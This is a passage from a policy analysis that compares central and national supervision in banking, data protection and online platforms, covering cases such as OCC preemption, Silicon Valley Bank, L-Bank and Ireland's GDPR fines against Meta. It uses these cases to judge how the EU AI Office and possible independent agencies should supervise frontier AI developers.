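In the rotation study, federal examiners applied the same rules more strictly than state examiners did. But federal supervision can also be more lenient, when a federal agency removes state rules. By 2004, many states had passed laws against predatory lending, meaning mortgages whose terms exploit the borrower. That year the OCC exempted national banks from these laws, while lenders outside its supervision still had to obey them.

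Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, treated the exemption as an experiment and compared the exempted banks with two groups. The first was national banks in states without such laws, which gained nothing from the exemption and so show how national banks would have behaved anyway. The second was other lenders in states with such laws, which show what was happening in those local markets. The exempted banks made more loans than either group with prepayment penalties, which are fees for paying off a mortgage early and can trap a borrower in an expensive loan. They also made more loans on which the debt can grow because the payments don't cover the interest.

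The published version, *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, found that lenders still subject to state law changed too, offering riskier contracts in counties where the exempted banks had a large market share. A state's remaining rules evidently protected borrowers less once important competitors no longer had to follow similar ones.

A descriptive study by Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia and Alan White found that national banks' share of subprime lending (loans to borrowers with weak credit) rose sharply between 2004 and 2007, according to a summary by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group. The biggest rise, from 9% to 20%, was in states where strict laws had applied to national banks until the banks were exempted in 2004. Subprime lending was booming nationwide, though, so the exemption can't account for all of the increase.

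A later study linked the exemption to more defaults and riskier lending. According to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010), a Columbia Law School programme on state attorneys general funded the study. The finding deserves some caution because state attorneys general enforce state consumer law and had an obvious interest in the result. The work by Di Maggio and colleagues has similar findings and is better evidence because it compares the exempted banks with two different groups.

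None of this shows that federal rules are generally weaker than state ones. The OCC removed protections without replacing them with equally strong ones. A federal AI law that did the same could make developers less careful, even with excellent examiners, because examiners can't easily enforce a duty that is no longer in the law.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had both a state and a federal supervisor, and neither prevented its failure in March 2023. The bank had a California charter and belonged to the Federal Reserve System. It held long-term bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover fully. On 9 March, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

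Supervisors knew about some of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses more than a year before it failed. In late 2021, Federal Reserve examiners found basic faults in the bank's plans for coping with a loss of deposits. By the time it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. California's banking department concluded in a separate review that regulators had not done enough to make the bank fix known problems quickly. The supervisors' main failure was therefore not acting on what they knew, though they had also underestimated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew.

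Correia and colleagues studied every commercial bank examination in the United States from 2000 to 2023 and found that supervisors are usually good at predicting which banks will fail within the next year. Supervisors examine troubled banks more than twice as often as they did before the trouble began. More than 80% of failed banks had faced a public enforcement action, compared with 35% of surviving banks. Supervisors usually choose when to close a failing bank, and sudden withdrawals very rarely force the decision.

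Most of those banks declined slowly as borrowers stopped paying, which gave supervisors time to issue a warning, wait for a response and then take a firmer line. But Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew their money within hours. An AI developer's problems could also become urgent overnight, for instance if somebody stole a model that supervisors had already called poorly protected. A supervisor that is good at spotting problems but slow to require fixes would then act too late.

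In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who once led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation, looks for deeper causes. Congress has never said how safe supervisors should make banks, so examiners have no clear standard for when to stop a risky practice that breaks no rule. Their superiors therefore find it hard to judge whether examiners are doing the job well. Agencies respond by standardizing examiners' work, which can discourage the independent judgement that makes supervision useful.

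CSBS argued in 2012 that the "productive tension" between state and federal supervisors guards against both laxity and excessive zeal. At Silicon Valley Bank, both supervisors still moved too slowly. One case can't show that shared supervision fails in general, and Tarullo warns against reading too much into the failures of 2023. But two supervisors can easily wait for the same bank to respond to the same warnings, particularly when they write those warnings together.

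Tarullo found that the shortcomings lasted for several years under both Republican and Democratic appointees, so a change of leadership would probably not have solved the problem. But leaders can make it worse. In October 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its bank supervision staff by 30%. State banking departments keep their examiners when the Federal Reserve cuts its own, which is a reason to keep some capacity at the local level even if the central supervisor is normally better.

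## What courts and parliaments require of a central supervisor

The bank studies measured results, such as how much risk banks took, so they can't show whether a central supervisor had the right to give orders. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two parts of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from consent and accountability. People elect representatives, who create an authority by law and can question it, replace its leaders or change its powers. Output legitimacy comes from results, when an authority solves problems that people want solved.

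A supervisor can draw legitimacy from answering to voters or from getting good results, and the two can conflict. A supervisor that takes orders from an elected minister answers to voters, but the minister may want it to spare a large employer before an election. An independent supervisor can resist such pressure, but voters have no easy way to remove it if it does badly. European bank supervision relies heavily on results for its legitimacy, since EU law forbids politicians to instruct either the ECB or national supervisors. Courts have accepted this on certain conditions. The oldest limit on EU agencies comes from a dispute over scrap metal.

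### Limits on delegating discretion

In the 1950s, the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, was short of scrap iron. Steel companies had to pay into a scheme that kept the price of European scrap below the price of imports, and private-law agencies in Brussels calculated what each company owed. Meroni, an Italian steel business, didn't pay. When the Community's executive, the High Authority, ordered it to, Meroni went to court and argued that nobody had properly explained the bill. Patrin (2021), in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, studied the archived case file and found that Meroni also complained that big Italian steel companies dominated the agencies, which makes the case partly about regulatory capture.

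In 1958 the court annulled the payment orders and set the rule that the High Authority could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", whose use judges could check strictly against objective criteria. It could not delegate so much discretion that an agency would in effect make economic policy, because that would upset the treaty's balance of powers between institutions.

The Meroni doctrine still applies to EU agencies and limits the discretion they can be given. Discretion over how to respond to a firm is half of what Wills means by supervision, so an agency becomes more open to legal challenge the more it works like a true supervisor.

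The Court of Justice relaxed the doctrine in 2014. Two years earlier, the EU had let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) in emergencies. The United Kingdom, then an EU member, argued that this gave the agency too much political discretion.

In *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld ESMA's power because it had narrow limits. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat that national authorities had failed to deal with. It had to notify those authorities first and review each measure at least every three months. *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019) welcomes the judgment for making the Meroni doctrine, which limits the delegation of powers to agencies, more flexible.

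It is uncertain how far the Court of Justice has relaxed the Meroni limits on delegating powers to EU agencies. In 2024 the EU created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which will directly supervise 40 financial groups and can fine them. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) says this confirms that EU law now allows substantial delegation. But legislators created AMLA, and the Court might not agree with them about how much delegation is lawful. In a June 2024 case on the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, it held that the Commission is responsible for endorsing a plan to wind up a bank. Petit and Beck's *10 years of Banking Union case law* (2024), a study for the European Parliament, says this judgment seems to revive Meroni.

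The ECB has a stronger legal position than an EU agency because the EU treaties created it and expressly allow governments to give it specific supervisory tasks. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, is also a treaty institution, so a new agency for AI would start with less legal freedom than the AI Office has now.

### A bank that wanted its national supervisor

Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, or L-Bank, is a development bank owned entirely by a German state. In September 2014 the ECB classed it as significant because its assets exceeded the €30 billion threshold. L-Bank wanted to remain under German supervision, which the rules allow in "particular circumstances" that make ECB supervision inappropriate. L-Bank argued that it qualified because it was practically impossible for it to become insolvent, so German supervision would be enough to protect financial stability.

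The General Court of the European Union explained in *The General Court dismisses the action brought by the Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2017) that a bank of L-Bank's size could avoid ECB supervision only if national authorities would be better able to meet the law's objectives, which include applying high standards consistently. L-Bank had argued only that national authorities would be good enough, which did not meet that test.

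L-Bank argued on appeal that it should keep its national supervisor if that supervisor would do at least as well as the ECB, and that nobody could ever pass the General Court's test. In *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments and held that the ECB keeps the bank if the two supervisors would do equally well. Late in the case, L-Bank had also claimed that German supervision would be better, given the variety of laws and authorities it dealt with, but the judges found this unsupported claim far from sufficient.

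Economic theory gives some support to L-Bank's position, since a safe regional lender probably does little harm abroad and size matters little in Colliard's model. But applying a size threshold is much easier than comparing supervisors for every bank. If an AI law adopted the same test, a developer would have to prove that a national authority would do better than the central one, which would be hard before the national authority had examined anything.

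The judges also held that the ECB has exclusive competence over the main supervisory tasks for every bank, and that national authorities carry out some of those tasks for smaller banks under the ECB's control. The General Court called this "decentralised implementation". *What Role is left for National Authorities within the Single Supervisory Mechanism* (Anzini, 2019) finds the reasoning unconvincing because it leaves national supervisors with no autonomous competence in the system.

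L-Bank soon left ECB supervision through legislation instead. On 20 May 2019, twelve days after the bank lost its appeal, EU legislators adopted a directive that exempted it from the EU's rules on prudential supervision, which concerns banks' soundness. Legislators were free to make an exception to the size threshold that the court had to apply as written.

### The German court's conditions

Two months later, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a different view of who holds the power to supervise smaller banks. In *If interpreted strictly, the framework for the European Banking Union* (2019), it rejected complaints that the EU had exceeded its authority and violated Germans' right to democracy by transferring bank supervision, but it insisted on a narrow reading of the law. The court held that national authorities supervise smaller banks with their own powers rather than powers lent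 by the ECB, and that transferring all bank supervision to the ECB would have gone beyond what the treaties allow.

This is hard to reconcile with L-Bank, although the German judges said that the two rulings were compatible. In practice the rulings can coexist as long as the ECB leaves most small banks to national authorities. A dispute would become likely if the ECB tried to take over routine supervision of those banks. Felix Hufeld, then president of BaFin, the German financial supervisor, welcomed the German ruling for recognizing national authorities' primary powers, as BaFin's *Banking union legally valid* (2019) reports.

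The German court also considered both parts of legitimacy. It was concerned that the ECB already had a far-reaching mandate over monetary policy, and that independent supervision weakened democratic control further. It accepted this because independence makes supervision more effective and protects it from politicians and companies, but it also required the ECB to stay within its legal powers, report to EU institutions and national parliaments, and face review in court. The judges added that elected legislators must remain able to change or revoke the laws that establish the EU's independent agencies.

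The court had similar concerns about BaFin, because German ministers can't instruct the agency when it does work for the European system. Here too the court relied on safeguards, including the German parliament's special rights to information. A national supervisor therefore doesn't automatically answer to its country's voters. A national AI authority with strong legal independence might be closer to the public than the AI Office but no easier for the public to control.

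### How the ECB answers to parliaments

The European Parliament can veto the appointment of the chair and vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board and must approve the chair's dismissal. The chair appears at public hearings, presents an annual report and can be called to confidential meetings. The ECB must answer members' written questions within five weeks. It also has duties towards national parliaments and the euro area's finance ministers.

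Parliament can help change the capital rules that the ECB applies, but only national governments, acting unanimously, can change the regulation that gave the ECB its supervisory powers. Parliament can't instruct the ECB in an individual case, and its members can't see most of what the ECB knows about a bank.

Maricut-Akbik's *Overseeing the European Central Bank in Banking Supervision* examines 13 public hearings and 283 letters containing parliamentary questions from October 2013 to April 2018. Members of the European Parliament mostly asked for information or for the reasons behind a decision. The ECB was willing to explain itself but rarely agreed to change a policy. These records may understate Parliament's influence, because an official who expects a public hearing may avoid a decision that would be hard to defend, and nobody can count the decisions avoided.

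Secrecy explains only part of the weakness. *Holding the supervisor to account* (Maricut-Akbik) found that members of the European Parliament had a poor record of asking relevant questions and that the format of the hearings was a problem. Confidential meetings before the hearings are reportedly much more confrontational, but the public can't tell whether they achieve anything. *Can the European Parliament make the European Central Bank accountable?* (Maricut-Akbik) suggests publishing some supervisory decisions after a delay or once a bank is failing. Under a similar rule for AI, the supervisor could publish an examination report after the developer had withdrawn the model, when the commercial secrets in the report would matter less.

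### Review boards and courts

L-Bank's dispute shows how the ECB's internal review works. The bank asked the Administrative Board of Review to review its classification decision on 6 October 2014, had a hearing 17 days later and received an opinion on 20 November that the decision was lawful. The ECB's Supervisory Board must take such an opinion into account and prepare a new draft decision, even if the content stays the same. When L-Bank later argued in court that the ECB had given inadequate reasons, the judges read the ECB's decision together with the review board's opinion and found the reasons sufficient. An internal review can therefore help a supervisor in court as well as protect a firm.

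EU judges give the ECB considerable room for judgement. *Digitalization*, by the law firm White & Case, notes that EU judges have limited power to review discretionary decisions, whereas German courts traditionally review such decisions more closely. Moving a bank from national to central supervision may therefore weaken the courts' check on the supervisor's judgement.

Judges are stricter about procedure. The General Court has annulled several decisions in which the Single Resolution Board set banks' contributions to a rescue fund, mostly on procedural grounds. Litigation over its fines also led the ECB to be more open about how it calculates them. The Court of Justice protected the right of the Latvian bank Trasta Komercbanka to challenge the loss of its licence, even though the liquidator had dismissed the bank's lawyer.

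In the same case, the Court held that Trasta's shareholders could not sue because the decision did not directly concern them. Members of the public would find it even harder to sue. Companies can go to court if they think a supervisor is too strict, but people who think it is too lenient usually can't, so they depend more on parliaments.

Sharing the work between national and EU authorities also affects which courts have jurisdiction. When national authorities prepare an ECB decision on a large shareholding in a bank, only EU courts may review the preparatory work. The Court of Justice established this in a case about Silvio Berlusconi's stake in an Italian bank. If national AI authorities gathered evidence for a decision that only the AI Office could make, developers might likewise have to challenge that evidence in the EU courts.

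### An AI supervisor inside the Commission

The AI Office has no independence of this kind. Its staff work for the EU's commissioners, who must by treaty act independently of national governments but who also propose laws, negotiate trade agreements and need those governments' support. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, point out that the EU requires independence of some national authorities, such as those for data protection, but not of its own digital enforcers.

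The Commission has some advantages over the ECB in input legitimacy. The European Parliament approves the commissioners and can force them all to resign, and legislators can change the AI Act without unanimity among governments. But the Commission's political leaders may have reasons unrelated to AI safety to be lenient or harsh with a company.

Trade pressure is the clearest example, since most frontier developers are American. Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) reports that the United States has openly demanded concessions on digital regulation in return for lower steel tariffs, and that in August 2025 President Trump threatened to sanction EU officials who enforced the law on online platforms. Zenner and Koomen say that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after tariff threats, and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen,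 personally directed the delay of a fine against Google in early 2026.

These episodes show pressure more clearly than bad enforcement. The Commission eventually ruled against Apple and Meta, and it fined X in December 2025. As of March 2026, Bruegel found little evidence that the Commission's enforcement needed improving, but it warned that a decision not to investigate leaves little evidence behind. It also warned that enforcement could become excessive if the Commission penalized foreign companies to make Europe less dependent on their technology.

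### The case for an independent agency

Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why independence might help. Suppose the EU gains 3 from enforcing a rule and the United States loses 2, while a trade war would make each side lose 5. If the United States credibly threatens a trade war, the EU does better by giving way, because enforcement would leave it with −2 instead of 0. If an independent agency will enforce the rule whatever happens, the United States loses 2 by accepting enforcement and 7 by starting a trade war, so it does better by not retaliating.

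The conclusion depends on the United States making this calculation. In January 2026 it threatened to retaliate against the United Kingdom over Ofcom's investigation of X, even though the British government doesn't control the regulator's investigations. Bruegel considers such threats empty in the long run. But a foreign government could also press the EU to weaken the law itself, and an independent agency couldn't prevent that.

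Evidence from other regulators is mildly favourable to independence. Koop and Hanretty, whom Bruegel cites, studied competition authorities in 30 countries and found that formally independent ones had better reputations for the quality of their work. Other research found that independence improved competition enforcement only when governments gave up control in practice. A survey of research on utilities and finance found that independence either helped or had no significant effect. The researchers compared countries with different laws and institutions, so these results are weaker than the best evidence from bank supervision.

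Zenner, head of office for a German member of the European Parliament, and Koomen, an independent analyst, propose a Digital Enforcement Agency covering AI models, online platforms and some data protection cases. Under their plan, the EU would create it by converting an existing EU agency in Brussels during the 2028–2034 budget period. Joint teams of agency and national staff would supervise each company, much as joint teams supervise banks.

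| | ECB bank supervision | AI Office | Proposed agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Parliament can veto the chair | Commissioners, whom Parliament approves as a group | Commission proposes the chair, Parliament examines the choice, Council appoints |
| Political instructions | Law forbids them | Staff answer to commissioners | Law would forbid them |
| Money | Fees from banks | EU budget, with no fees from model providers under the AI Act | Protected budget and company fees |
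| Legal discretion | Wide, within tasks the treaties allow | Wide, as part of a treaty institution | Limited by Meroni |

To reduce the legal risk, Zenner and Koomen would have the Commission still decide which models carry systemic risk, while the agency would investigate, inspect and fine. This would limit the agency's independence, because a Commission under pressure could decline to designate a model. Zenner and Koomen acknowledge that their design would not fully resolve the constitutional tension between strong enforcement powers and limited political oversight, and they want treaty changes in the long run.

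Bruegel supports an independent agency for online platforms but not yet for AI. It thinks the people who enforce the AI rules should stay close to the people who draft them while the rules are changing so quickly. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no provisions on general-purpose models, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act before it had fully taken effect. Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant rules will have been in force for two years by the time the agency they propose starts work. But two years is not long in AI, and the rules may still need frequent changes.

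Bruegel also considers the Meroni problem fairly small for AI, because it expects the enforcer mostly to check whether products comply with set requirements. The problem would be small for an agency that checked documents, but Bruegel notes that judging whether a developer has done enough about systemic risk is complex and partly subjective. An agency that avoided such judgements would face less legal risk but be less useful as a supervisor of frontier AI.

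Separation would take time and would not create many new specialists. Bruegel expects a platform agency to take three to four years to set up. Zenner and Koomen want about ten staff for each company in each area of law, including 140 for AI models and data. Most of the agency's total staff would come from the Commission's enforcement units, for which they use planned rather than current staff numbers. If the AI Office is short of examiners, moving the existing ones to another employer won't fix the shortage, though income from fees might later help to hire more.

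A milder reform would keep enforcement in the Commission but give it separate staff. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), from a think tank whose members include several large technology companies, recommends separate teams for legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy. Keeping enforcement in the Commission would avoid the Meroni problem, but the enforcement team would still answer to the same commissioners unless the EU also changed who makes the final decision.

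Under the AI Act, the Commission must assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency. The second assessment will require the Commission to judge whether to give up some of its own powers.

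## The EU's record with data protection and large online platforms

The EU has supervised many of the same technology companies under two laws that put different authorities in charge. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, the lead authority is the one in the country where a company has its main EU base, which is Ireland for Meta, Google and TikTok. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, the European Commission supervises the largest ones itself. GDPR enforcement has a reputation for delay, and comparing it with the DSA gives some idea of how much of the delay came from national supervision.

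### From a complaint to a €390 million fine

In April 2018, Facebook told its users to accept new terms of service or delete their accounts. On the day the GDPR took effect, an Austrian complained about Facebook's terms and a Belgian about Instagram's, according to SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland nearly €400 million* (2023). Both argued that Meta was forcing people to consent to its use of their data.

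The Austrian authority couldn't decide the Facebook case because Meta's EU subsidiary is in Dublin. It passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which opened an inquiry on 20 August 2018, according to its final decision (Data Protection Commission, 2022).

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to use personal data, such as the user's consent or the need to fulfil a contract. Meta relied on the contract ground, arguing that personalized advertising was part of the service it had promised. In its draft decision, the Irish authority accepted that the law allowed this in principle. But it found that Meta had failed to tell users clearly which ground it was using for what, and it proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million in the Facebook case, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission increases Meta fines to €390m after European ruling* (2023).

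Other national authorities can object to a lead authority's draft decision. Ten of the 47 authorities involved rejected the Irish view of the contract ground, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta fined €390 million over GDPR breaches* (2023). When talks failed, the Irish authority had to refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, a joint body of national authorities whose decisions in such disputes are binding.

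In December 2022 the board ruled that Meta could not rely on the contract ground for personalized advertising. It ordered Ireland to fine Meta for this breach and to set a much higher fine for the unclear explanations. The board reasoned that Meta could absorb the proposed fine as "an acceptable cost of doing business". For comparison, it cited Luxembourg's €746 million fine against Amazon and Ireland's own €225 million fine against WhatsApp.

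Ireland issued its final decisions on 31 December 2022, more than four and a half years after the complaints. It fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram. About a third of the increase in the Facebook case came from the extra breach, and most came from the fines for unclear explanations, which Ireland raised to between €140 million and €160 million for the same conduct.

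The board was less able to make up for gaps in the evidence. According to Silicon Republic's *EU regulator criticises how Ireland's DPC investigated Meta*, the board said the Irish inquiry had gathered too few facts to decide whether Meta needed users' consent for some other uses of their data. It ordered a new investigation. The Irish authority considered the essential facts simple and undisputed, refused to begin what it called an "open-ended and speculative investigation", and took the board to court.

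IAPP's *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC* reports that the EU's General Court ruled for the European Data Protection Board in January 2025. That was more than six and a half years after the complaints. The board depended on a local authority for its facts, like the central supervisor in the model by Carletti and colleagues.

### Ireland's critics and its defence

The Meta case wasn't unusually slow. Meta reported a data breach in September 2018, and the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced a €251 million fine for it more than six years later. In September 2026 the authority fined Google €403 million (Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026)). That case grew out of complaints dating back to 2018 (The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026)). Rudl's *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*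 (2026), published on the German site netzpolitik.org, calls Ireland a bottleneck.

One authority had to handle many large cases at once. When it announced the €390 million in fines, it still had 12 other inquiries into Meta open.

Campaigners also accuse the Irish authority of avoiding decisions. Ekō's *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta* describes the case of a Norwegian who complained about Meta in 2024. In April 2026 the authority asked the complainant to consider dropping the complaint so that it could record an amicable settlement. This is a single case reported by a campaign group, so it is weak evidence of how often the authority does this.

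The Irish authority has a reasonable defence. Most of the other authorities did not object to its reading of the law in the Meta case, though some may have left the argument to others. Objections don't always lead to a formal dispute either. In a case about 12 data breaches at Meta, Ireland reached agreement with the two objecting authorities without involving the board (IAPP's *Irish DPC fines Meta 17M euros over 2018 data breaches*). The board's instructions could also be hard to follow. It told Ireland to find out whether it could estimate Meta's financial gain from its infringements, but gave no method even after Ireland asked for one.

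Regulators outside Ireland gave The Irish Times (2023) differing views. Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, said some investigations had taken too long and that he would have set higher fines. Others blamed Irish legislation, which one regulator said made investigations convoluted. If they are right, the Irish parliament could fix part of the problem without supervision moving to Brussels.

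Collecting fines is slower still. The authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable. Companies can also challenge the joint board's decisions in court. In February 2026 the Court of Justice overturned an order dismissing WhatsApp's challenge to a 2021 board decision as inadmissible (Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice upholds WhatsApp's appeal*).

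The Meta dispute fits the theory that home supervisors are too lenient and host supervisors too tough. Ireland proposed the low fine, and supervisors in countries where Meta only had customers wanted a higher one. But Luxembourg was Amazon's home supervisor when it imposed the €746 million fine, so home supervisors are not always lenient. Ireland may also have proposed the low fine because it misread a new law, not because it wanted to protect Meta.

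### Deadlines instead of a new supervisor

The EU has responded by changing the procedure while leaving national authorities in the lead. According to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, Regulation 2025/2518 sets common rules and deadlines for cross-border complaints and investigations, and applies to cases that begin after 2 April 2027. Under the June 2025 deal between Parliament and national governments, an investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Ireland's Facebook inquiry took 52 months, including the dispute before the board.

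The regulation also standardizes the test for whether a complaint is admissible (Pingen 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). Authorities will be able to settle some complaints without the full procedure. This should free staff for harder cases, but it could also encourage the kind of settlement that Ekō objects to. The deadlines won't give authorities more investigators or make Irish courts confirm fines faster.

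### The Commission takes charge of the largest platforms

The DSA applies special rules to platforms and search engines whose monthly users number at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. The Commission decides which services qualify (EU Law Analysis, 2026). The companies that run them must assess every year what serious risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content, and take steps to reduce them. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Loyens & Loeff, *The Commission takes the lead*).

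On 6 November 2026, the European Commission's list of services supervised under the Digital Services Act (DSA) had 28 current entries. Ireland was the home country for 17 of them, so supervision by the home country, as under the GDPR, would again have given Irish regulators most of the work. One of the 17 is ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a very large search engine in August 2026. OpenAI therefore answers to the Commission for ChatGPT under the DSA and to the AI Office for its models.

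Companies help pay for the supervision through an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions that set the first fees for Meta and TikTok. The Commission had put its method for counting users in those individual decisions, but the law required a general rule that Parliament and governments could block. The court let the fees stand for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the procedure. A fee capped at a share of net income would raise nothing from an AI developer that was losing money.

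By November 2026 the Commission had opened formal proceedings over 13 services and fined three companies a total of €870 million. The first fine, in December 2025, was against X for breaking transparency rules, including by putting misleading blue checkmarks on accounts.

| Case | Supervisor | Starting point | Time to decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, advertising | Ireland | Inquiry opened, August 2018 | 52 months | €210 million |
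| Meta, data breach | Ireland | Company's report, September 2018 | About 75 months | €251 million |
| Google, location data | Ireland | First complaints, 2018 | About 8 years | €403 million |
| X | Commission | Proceedings opened, December 2023 | Almost 24 months | €120 million |
| AliExpress | Commission | Proceedings opened, March 2024 | 28 months | €550 million |
| Temu | Commission | Proceedings opened, October 2024 | 19 months | €200 million |

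The Commission has achieved its fastest results without fines. On 22 April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to impose emergency measures. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days and made a binding commitment in August. After fining X and Temu, the Commission also accepted their plans for correcting their breaches. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that Temu's came five months after its fine.

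Progress with Meta has been slower. The Commission opened proceedings over Facebook and Instagram in April and May 2024. In November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

On 3 December, 31 months after opening its investigation, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had not protected users from scam advertisements. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. If so, central supervision had not solved the problem in that time. Meta can still contest the findings, and the DSA sets no deadline for ending a case.

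### What national coordinators still do

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, which supervises smaller platforms based there. The coordinators also sit on the European Board for Digital Services, which the Commission consults before making a final decision against a large platform. Unlike the data protection board, this board can't overrule the main supervisor.

National coordinators can also enforce some of the DSA's general duties against very large platforms when the Commission hasn't opened proceedings over the same breach. In May 2026 Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, began inquiries into Facebook's and Instagram's recommendation feeds. Meta went to court to stop them, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026). Splitting the work by type of duty lets companies dispute which regulator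 is in charge, even under a law meant to centralize supervision.

### Did centralizing make the difference?

The Commission has been faster so far. Its three cases that ended in fines took about two years on average, less than half as long as Ireland's Facebook inquiry. Counting from the Commission's first request for information would add only two to four months to each case.

But the comparison overstates the Commission's speed. It has had powers over these platforms only since 2023, so no finished case could have taken as long as Ireland's slowest ones. The difficult cases, such as Meta's, are still open and will raise the average when they end. The Commission can also choose which cases to pursue, while a data protection authority has to handle the complaints it receives.

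The laws also differ in ways that affect speed. Ireland had to circulate its draft to dozens of authorities, any of which could object, while the Commission only has to consult the coordinators. A national supervisor with the Commission's freedom might have finished sooner. The Commission's investigators can also start from the platforms' yearly risk assessments.

Centralization has a clearer advantage in consistency, because companies can't get a different interpretation of the DSA's risk duties by moving from Dublin to Amsterdam. The GDPR's joint board produced a common answer too, but only after a long dispute. It is harder to tell whether the Commission treats similar companies alike. By November 2026, the Commission had sent requests for information to Google, Amazon and Apple but had opened no DSA proceedings against them. They may have complied better, or the Commission may have had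 other priorities.

Secrecy makes the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA) difficult to check. Fabbri (2026) notes in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission presumes the evidence it collects should stay confidential. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the full decision against X before the Commission published it.

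The evidence on expertise favours neither national nor EU supervision. The joint board criticized Ireland's fact-finding, but Italy's data protection authority has shown considerable technical skill. In November 2026 it fined Meta €805 million over the Facebook app's access to photos on Android phones, almost as much as the Commission's three DSA fines combined. *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the authority's engineers had installed the app and recorded what it did. Meta can halve the fine by complying with the authority's orders and paying within the appeal period.

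Italy could act without Ireland because the case rested on separate privacy rules for phones and other devices, which the GDPR's lead-authority system doesn't cover. Panetta, in *The Garante's recent 805M euro sanction on the ePrivacy Directive*, says the fine shows that authorities can enforce those rules on their own. The engineers also had access that AI supervisors often lack, because anyone can install Facebook on a phone. A host authority can test a chatbot on sale in its country in much the same way, but it would need the developer's cooperation to examine a model used only inside the company.

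## What the EU AI Office has done so far

The EU chose central supervision for the most capable AI models from the start, as it had for the largest online platforms. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out this enforcement. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are safe and lawful, enforce most of the rules on AI systems. A model is the trained program, and a system is a product built with it, such as a chatbot or software that ranks job applicants.

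The Act's recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, justify this division mainly on the grounds that the EU can make better use of its specialists if it keeps them together. That argument depends heavily on whether the AI Office has the specialists.

The rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most frontier developers are American, so the AI Office is a host supervisor for nearly all of them.

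### What moved to Brussels in 2026

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, changed how supervision is divided between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office was already responsible for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. The Omnibus adds systems built by another company in the same corporate group. Without this change, a developer might have changed its supervisor by putting its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries, much as banks can change theirs by switching between subsidiaries and branches.

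The Omnibus also gives the Commission responsibility for AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that count as one themselves. ChatGPT falls under the AI Office both because OpenAI makes the model and because the product already counts as a very large search engine.

National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even when the developer of the underlying model built them. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, these include products under the EU safety laws listed in the Act's first annex, such as medical devices, and systems used by courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions.

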